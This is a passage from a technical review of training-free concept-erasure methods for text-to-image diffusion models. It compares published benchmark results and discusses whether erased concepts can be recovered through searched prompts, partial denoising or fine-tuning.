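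Small differences in FID are unreliable, though. With Melania Trump as the target, CARE disturbed pictures of Anne Hathaway slightly more than AdaVD did in the full test (6.9 against 6.5), but less in the smaller test (5.1 against 6.9).

CARE also had trouble erasing several targets at once. When it erased Snoopy and Mickey Mouse together, Mickey's CLIP score was 22.6, compared with 19.9 for AdaVD, which means CARE erased Mickey less thoroughly. But CARE changed other characters less than AdaVD did.

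The choice of retained concepts can matter more than the choice between the two methods. CARE brought Bruce Lee's CLIP score down to 17.2 with a bank of concepts unrelated to the test, but with a bank of related concepts the score was 22.9, worse than AdaVD's. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* explains that retained concepts too similar to the target protect part of what makes it recognisable. This doesn't explain why the FID for Tom Cruise also rose, from 6.5 to 10.0.

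### Erasing a hundred celebrities

Platforms may need to remove many people at once. Li and colleagues erased 10, 50 and 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then generated 500 images of the erased people and 500 of 100 other celebrities. They used face-recognition software for celebrities to identify the people in the images. Sun and colleagues used the same design and reran most of the same methods. The table gives the recognition rates, in per cent, after erasing 100 celebrities, first for those erased and then for the others.

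| Edit | Test by Li and colleagues | Test by Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 / 90 | 99 / 98 |
| UCE | 0 / 21 | 59 / 77 |
| RECE | 2 / 24 | 0 / 22 |
| Concept Ablation | 43 / 59 | 1 / 11 |
| MACE | 5 / 80 | 8 / 92 |
| SPEED | 6 / 86 | 5 / 93 |
| OCE | – | 3 / 94 |

In tests by both its developers and its competitors, SPEED erased nearly all the targets, and the recognition rate for other celebrities stayed at about 95% of its value before the edit. MACE also did well in both tests but took about half an hour, compared with 5.0 seconds for SPEED, 4.3 for OCE and 2.1 for UCE. Sun and colleagues object that SPEED's time leaves out the preparation of its preserved list. OCE also has a preparatory step, which takes 3 seconds but is done only once.

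The results for UCE are so different that the two groups can't have run the same edit. In Li and colleagues' test, UCE erased all the targets, but the CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 26.5 to 13.5, so the 0% in the table reflects general damage to the model more than precise erasure. Sun and colleagues' edit was milder and left more than half of the targets recognisable. A stronger ridge penalty or a larger weight on preserved concepts would produce this kind of difference, but neither paper reports its UCE settings in enough detail to confirm this. A claim that a new method "beats UCE" at this scale therefore depends on which version of UCE its developers tested.

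OCE slightly outperformed SPEED with 10, 50 and 100 targets. With 100 targets, it led by 1.8 points on both measures. Each figure is based on about 500 images, so chance alone produces differences of around 1.5 points.

Tuning is another possible explanation. Sun and colleagues gave the erasure term a different weight for each number of targets, and tried several weights on the same 100-celebrity test they report. With the weight they chose, 900, the software still recognised 3.4% of targets. With a weight of 600, it recognised 7.7%, more than with SPEED.

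The face-recognition software may also miss some of the damage. Many of the published percentages, such as 3.44%, do not equal a whole number of images out of 500, so both groups may have left some images out of the count, perhaps those in which the software found no face. If so, the scores would understate the damage from an edit that turned faces into blurs.

The 100 other celebrities in the test by Sun and colleagues were the same people whom OCE's formula preserved, so the result measures only how well the edit protects people on that list. The ordinary captions test distant concepts such as food and furniture. The test therefore doesn't measure damage to celebrities who were neither erased nor preserved, the kind of unlisted neighbour that the algebra suggests is at risk.

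These papers don't include the remaining comparisons between the new methods. None of them tests both Double Projections and SPEED, or both OCE and AdaVD. Sun and colleagues say they left out AdaVD, AGE and several others because of limited time and computing power. Scores from separate papers can't replace these tests, because the test images, the classifiers and even the unedited model's results differ between papers.

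### Models without separate text layers

Nearly all these numbers come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which date from 2022. In these models, the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers act only on text. Many newer image models are transformers that place text and image tokens in one sequence. Some of their layers have separate matrices for each kind of token, but single-stream layers use the same matrices for both.

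The usual edit is much riskier when text and image tokens share a matrix. If an editor computes $\Delta W=b\,w^\top$ from text vectors and adds it to the shared matrix, the matrix's output for every image token $x$ also shifts by $(w\cdot x)\,b$, whatever the prompt. A picture can have thousands of image tokens, and they change with the random seed and at every denoising step. To protect them with a null-space constraint, the editor would have to put all their directions on the preserved list. If those directions span the whole space, the constraint rules out every edit.

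A second difficulty is that no single vector $c$ represents the target in a transformer that processes text and image tokens in a joint sequence. The embedding of "golf ball" in a given prompt stays the same throughout generation in a cross-attention layer, but in a joint sequence the text tokens exchange information with the image, so the vector varies with the layer, the step and the partly generated image. One could give the text tokens their own copy of each shared matrix and edit only that copy, but this requires new software as well as new weights.

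For FLUX, both Zhang and colleagues and Sun and colleagues edit embedding layers instead, before the model combines text and image. This worked well for Double Projections, which had a residual target accuracy of 1.0%. UCE averaged 23.9%, but its results varied widely by object. It erased five objects completely but left gas pumps recognisable in 73% of images and golf balls in 76%. Both methods preserved other objects well. In their text, Zhang and colleagues give UCE's average preservation drop as 23.9%, but that is its residual target accuracy, and their table lists the drop as 2.2 points.

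Their test on FLUX has no fine-tuned baseline. They say Erased Stable Diffusion is incompatible with FLUX because it works on predicted noise, which FLUX does not produce. But Sun and colleagues report results for a version of it on FLUX. They used prompts that tend to produce nudity without naming it, and software detected nudity in 44% of images from the unedited model, 30% with UCE, and 23% with either OCE or Erased Stable Diffusion. The FID on ordinary captions was 30.4 with UCE, 26.3 with OCE and 55.4 with Erased Stable Diffusion, so the closed-form edits again changed unrelated pictures less.

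On Stable Diffusion 1.4, with the same kind of prompts, OCE reduced the rate from 52% to 11%. The weaker result on FLUX could come from the model, the text encoder or the layer the researchers edited. Sun and colleagues show only example pictures for objects, painters and celebrities on FLUX, and Li and colleagues do the same for SPEED on Stable Diffusion 3.

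## Is the erased concept still in the model?

After a successful edit, a prompt for a golf ball produces some other picture. People who say that the model has "erased" golf balls may mean any of four things:

- The target's name no longer produces it.
- No ordinary prompt produces it, whatever the wording.
- No linear predictor can find it in the model's internal vectors.
- The model has lost the ability to draw it.

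A model that has lost the ability to draw golf balls will not draw them for any prompt, including one that names them. Whether a linear predictor can detect the concept does not show whether the model can draw it. A text encoder may distinguish golf-ball prompts from others even if the image network cannot draw golf balls, and a network can use nonlinear differences that a linear predictor misses.

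The table sets out how far the algebra and the tests support each claim for Stable Diffusion, where most of the tests took place.

| Edit | The name fails | Every ordinary prompt fails | Linear predictors fail | The ability is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New key and value matrices (UCE, Double Projections, SPEED) | Mostly | Only for wordings close to the chosen vectors | No, because the text encoder is unchanged | No |
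| Projection of values or layer outputs (AdaVD, CARE, PARSE, CASE) | Mostly | Partly, depending on the phrases covered | No, for the same reason | No |
| Rotation of keys (OCE) | Mostly | Partly | No, because a rotation is invertible | No |
| LEACE | Not its aim | Not its aim | Yes, at the edited layer and on the data used to fit it | No |

The erasure goal of Zhang and colleagues covers only a set of target prompts, so even the claim about ordinary prompts goes beyond it. In examples from *Receler* (2023), models edited with UCE and Erased Stable Diffusion still generated the target concept when the prompt paraphrased it. CASE and PARSE cover more wordings, but neither can cover them all.

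### What the edit leaves in place

Write the U-Net's noise prediction as

$$F\big(z,\,t,\,W^{(1)}C,\,\dots,\,W^{(m)}C\big),$$

where $z$ is the latent, $t$ the denoising step, $C$ the matrix of text embeddings and $W^{(1)},\dots,W^{(m)}$ the key and value matrices. $F$ stands for the rest of the network, including the convolutions and the self-attention layers, through which parts of the picture influence one another. An edit such as UCE changes the matrices and leaves $F$, which holds about 98% of the U-Net's parameters, as it was. If $F$ could turn certain keys and values into a golf ball before the edit, it still can.

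In one case, we can prove that the edited model has kept the ability to draw golf balls. If the edit leaves every embedding of the empty prompt exactly unchanged, the edited network makes the same predictions as the original for that prompt, whatever the latent. It therefore still draws any golf ball that the original would have drawn from the empty prompt, though such golf balls may be rare.

For UCE, the text pathway may also still lead to the target. With one target $c$ and anchor $a$, UCE multiplies every key and value matrix by the same matrix:

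$$W^{(j)}=W_0^{(j)}M,\qquad M=I+(a-c)\,w^\top,\qquad \det M=1+w\cdot a-w\cdot c.$$

If this determinant is not zero, $M$ has an inverse, so some embedding gives the target's old keys and values in every layer at once. In the running example, with $p$ preserved and a ridge of 0.1, the determinant is 0.19 and this embedding is 6.7 times as long as the target's own. Ordinary prompts may not produce an embedding like this. The edit can therefore stop the target's name, and perhaps all its paraphrases, from producing the old outputs, while unusual inputs can still produce them.

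An exact edit that leaves the anchor unchanged gives the target and the anchor the same output, so $W(c-a)=0$ and the determinant is zero. In general, no embedding can then reproduce the target's old output exactly. But the edit removes only one direction out of 768 in each layer's input, and the rest of the network may still respond to a close match.

*No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) treats a concept's link to text and its visual patterns as separate problems. It rewrites the cross-attention matrices to break the link, then shrinks the self-attention matrices to weaken the patterns that remain. Both edits are closed-form, but they are only a starting point for fine-tuning, so the whole method is not training-free.

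### A feature hidden by one number

Samanta and colleagues studied concept removal in a network small enough to trace every feature. The network compresses 16 input numbers into 4 and then reconstructs them. Two of the inputs, A and B, have exactly opposite directions in the compressed layer. They wanted the network to stop reconstructing B but continue reconstructing A.

In 30 such networks, the researchers projected out B's direction. Detection of B, measured with the ranking score from the chest-radiograph study, fell from 0.853 to 0.499, which is chance. Because A and B shared one axis, the edit also raised the mean squared error for A from 0.0203 to 0.0457. LEACE did hardly better, with an error of 0.0440. Given how often A occurs and how large it is, a network that always reported zero for A would have an error of about 0.041, so neither edit left the network with any useful information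 to report about A.

The researchers then left the compressed layer unchanged and trained the output layer to keep B's output near zero. The error for A stayed at 0.0203 and detection of B fell to 0.504, so B appeared perfectly erased based on the outputs alone.

However, the network still held much of the information about B. Each output is $\max(0,\,s+b)$, where $s$ is a weighted sum of the compressed numbers and $b$ is a constant called the bias. For B's output, training had made $s+b$ negative for almost every input, so that output was almost always zero, whether or not B was present. In a larger set of 100 networks, restoring this one bias to its earlier value raised detection from 0.505 to 0.815. At a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B.

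A larger output alone does not show that a feature has returned. When Samanta and colleagues replaced the cut-off at zero with an absolute value, B's output also rose, but it rose more when A was present instead of B. The detection score was 0.159, far worse than chance. Testing whether an image model has recovered a concept likewise requires prompts that should not produce that concept.

Restoring the bias no longer worked when training could also change the compressed layer. Detection stayed at 0.501, and a linear predictor applied to the compressed layer scored only 0.511. A predictor built from decision trees still scored 0.722, so the layer contained information that the linear predictor had missed. That information was weak, and a little added noise lowered the score to 0.502.

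This result shows that a feature can remain in a network after the output stops responding to it, but it is weak evidence about image models. The researchers imposed the opposite directions, knew which input was the target, and needed a saved copy of the old bias. Adding one more layer to the network reduced detection after the repair to 0.538. Detecting a number is also much simpler than generating an image.

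### Finishing a picture that the original model began

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between methods that steer a model away from a concept and methods that destroy the model's ability to draw it. The team, which included two of UCE's developers, tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 after erasing ten objects and three painting styles from it, one at a time, using seven methods.

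In one test, the original model ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model ran the rest. If an edit had removed the ability to draw a church, the edited model should not be able to complete a church that the original model had only started.

The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the concept. Gradient ascent trains the model to make pictures of the target less likely, and STEREO combines fine-tuning with a search for prompts that still produce the concept. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced RECE, which repeats UCE's edit. The column on searched inputs reflects the general finding, also reported in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024), that searches over a model's inputs can often recover an erased concept.

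| Method | Target's name | Searched inputs | Finishing after 5 steps | Finishing after 10 steps | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 1.0 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

The unedited model scored 78.0% when it completed its own images. UCE came fairly close to this after ten steps, even though prompting it with the target's name produced the concept in only 4.4% of images. This result is expected from the structural argument, because UCE doesn't change the weights that form the image.

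The results for gradient ascent suggest that the original model had not already drawn most of the church after ten steps. The gradient ascent model received the same unfinished pictures and completed only 3.2% of them recognisably. But it also drew unrelated concepts much worse than the UCE model did, so general damage may explain part of its failure.

The same trade-off appears throughout the table. The two methods that best resisted recovery trained the image-forming weights, and they preserved unrelated concepts worst. Removing the ability itself may require much more damage to unrelated concepts than any closed-form edit in this test caused.

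Another of their tests masked the centre of a picture and had the edited model fill it in. A classifier detected the concept in 69.1% of UCE's completed pictures, but also in 61.7% of those from gradient ascent. The classifier's input was the whole picture, including the unmasked border, so these percentages are weak evidence of what the edited models drew. The CLIP score for the filled region alone, which is more informative, was 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 for UCE and 22.7 for STEREO.

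### Training the concept back in

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tested how quickly a little fine-tuning could reverse an edit. They erased ten objects and five painting styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with UCE and with Erased Stable Diffusion. They then fine-tuned each edited model, either on a few pictures of the target or with Erased Stable Diffusion's training objective reversed. The table gives average classifier accuracy on the ten objects, in per cent.

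| Erased with | Original model | After erasure | After training on pictures | After reversed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 74.9 | 11.2 | 58.3 | 48.8 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 74.9 | 0.5 | 47.0 | 76.7 |

Both kinds of fine-tuning took at most 500 steps. For the cassette player, both finished in under seven minutes on one consumer graphics card. Liu and Zhang conclude that the edits suppress concepts without eliminating them.

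The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that anyone with the weights and some pictures can quickly make the model draw the target again. Fine-tuning on pictures also teaches a model to draw concepts it was never trained on. To separate recovery from new learning, the researchers would have needed to fine-tune the model in the same way on such a concept and compare the speeds.

Some of the results look more like new learning. The similarity score for Caravaggio's style was 0.233 in the original model, fell to 0.085 after UCE, and rose to 0.884 after training on pictures. A model that had only regained its old ability should have returned to about 0.233. For golf balls, the same kind of training lowered accuracy from 68.5% to 15.0%.

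Liu and Zhang's notation suggests that the reversed training fitted the edited model to the original model's predictions, though they attribute the signal to the edited model in their discussion. If the predictions did come from the original, the test shows that a copy of the original can restore the concept, which is much less surprising than the edited model restoring it from its own predictions.

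With enough training, any model of this kind could learn to draw golf balls, so "the ability is gone" has a clear meaning only relative to the amount of computation allowed for restoring it. A reasonable standard is that restoring the concept should take about as much computation as teaching it to a model that never had it. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) reports how much computation each of its recovery tests uses, from one ordinary generation to more than an hour per concept.

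*Unstable Unlearning* (2024) reports that fine-tuning an edited model can also accidentally bring back an erased concept, sometimes in response to a prompt for something else. For example, a model edited to erase the concept of a car drew one when asked for an aeroplane. UCE, MACE and Erased Stable Diffusion each had this problem on at least one task, while three other methods appeared robust. This matters for openly released models because their users often fine-tune them for purposes unrelated to the erased concept.

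### Repeating the edit

RECE addresses the embeddings that still lead to the target after UCE's edit. After making that edit, it uses a least-squares formula to compute the embedding whose keys and values in the edited model come closest to the target's old ones. Another UCE edit then redirects this embedding to the anchor, and these two steps can be repeated. Every step has a closed form, and RECE took 3.4 seconds in total, compared with 1.2 for UCE.

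Gong and colleagues tested RECE, which repeats the UCE edit, on nudity with 4,703 prompts. A detector found 646 exposed body parts in the original model's images, 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE. Three methods of searching for inputs that bring nudity back succeeded in 64% of cases on average against UCE and 48% against RECE.

Repeated edits preserve other concepts less well because the first edit has already removed the part of the target that was easiest to separate from them. In the running example, after the null-space edit that sends $c$ to $a$ and holds $p$ fixed, no embedding gives the target's old output, $(0.8,\,0.6,\,0)$. The closest possible output is $(0.8,\,0,\,0)$, the part that the target shares with $p$. The shortest embedding that gives this output is $(0.54,\,-0.19,\,0.32)$, which has a cosine of 0.82 with $p$.

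Redirecting that embedding to the anchor moves $p$ by 1.6 if nothing protects it. If the second edit also holds $p$ fixed, the anchor's output moves by 2.9. The original target's output also changes and then points almost exactly along $p$, so the second edit largely undoes the first. RECE penalises changes to preserved concepts instead of forbidding them, so it can distribute the changes among concepts, but the overlap remains.

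To limit the damage, RECE penalises the length of the embedding it looks for. Gong and colleagues prove that an embedding of zero would leave the weights unchanged, but it would also erase nothing, so the strength of the penalty is a compromise between preservation and erasure. A stronger penalty changed the weights less and better preserved the images generated from ordinary captions. The number of exposed body parts did not rise steadily as the penalty increased, so within the range they tested, better preservation did not always mean weaker erasure.

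When Gong and colleagues ran five rounds for nudity, the embeddings from the first three still produced nudity, but those from the last two did not. They therefore settled on three rounds, since redirecting harmless embeddings would damage the model for no benefit.

In their object tests, the damage to other concepts varied with the target. UCE had already reduced accuracy on five of the ten objects to 0%, so they applied RECE only to the other five. For garbage trucks, target accuracy fell from 14.8% to 0%, but accuracy on the other nine objects fell from 78.7% to 65.4%. For churches, target accuracy fell from 8.4% to 2.0% with no loss elsewhere, although the penalty was as weak as it was for garbage trucks. The garbage truck accounts for all of RECE's average loss relative to UCE.

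Erasing many targets one after another does more damage to other concepts. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) tested sequences of 100 erasures on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with separate sequences for celebrities, styles and other targets. UCE and RECE had the lowest CLIP scores for the erased celebrities, but their scores for the retained celebrities dropped about as sharply. In the example pictures, both methods produced black images or noise for erased targets, retained concepts and ordinary captions.
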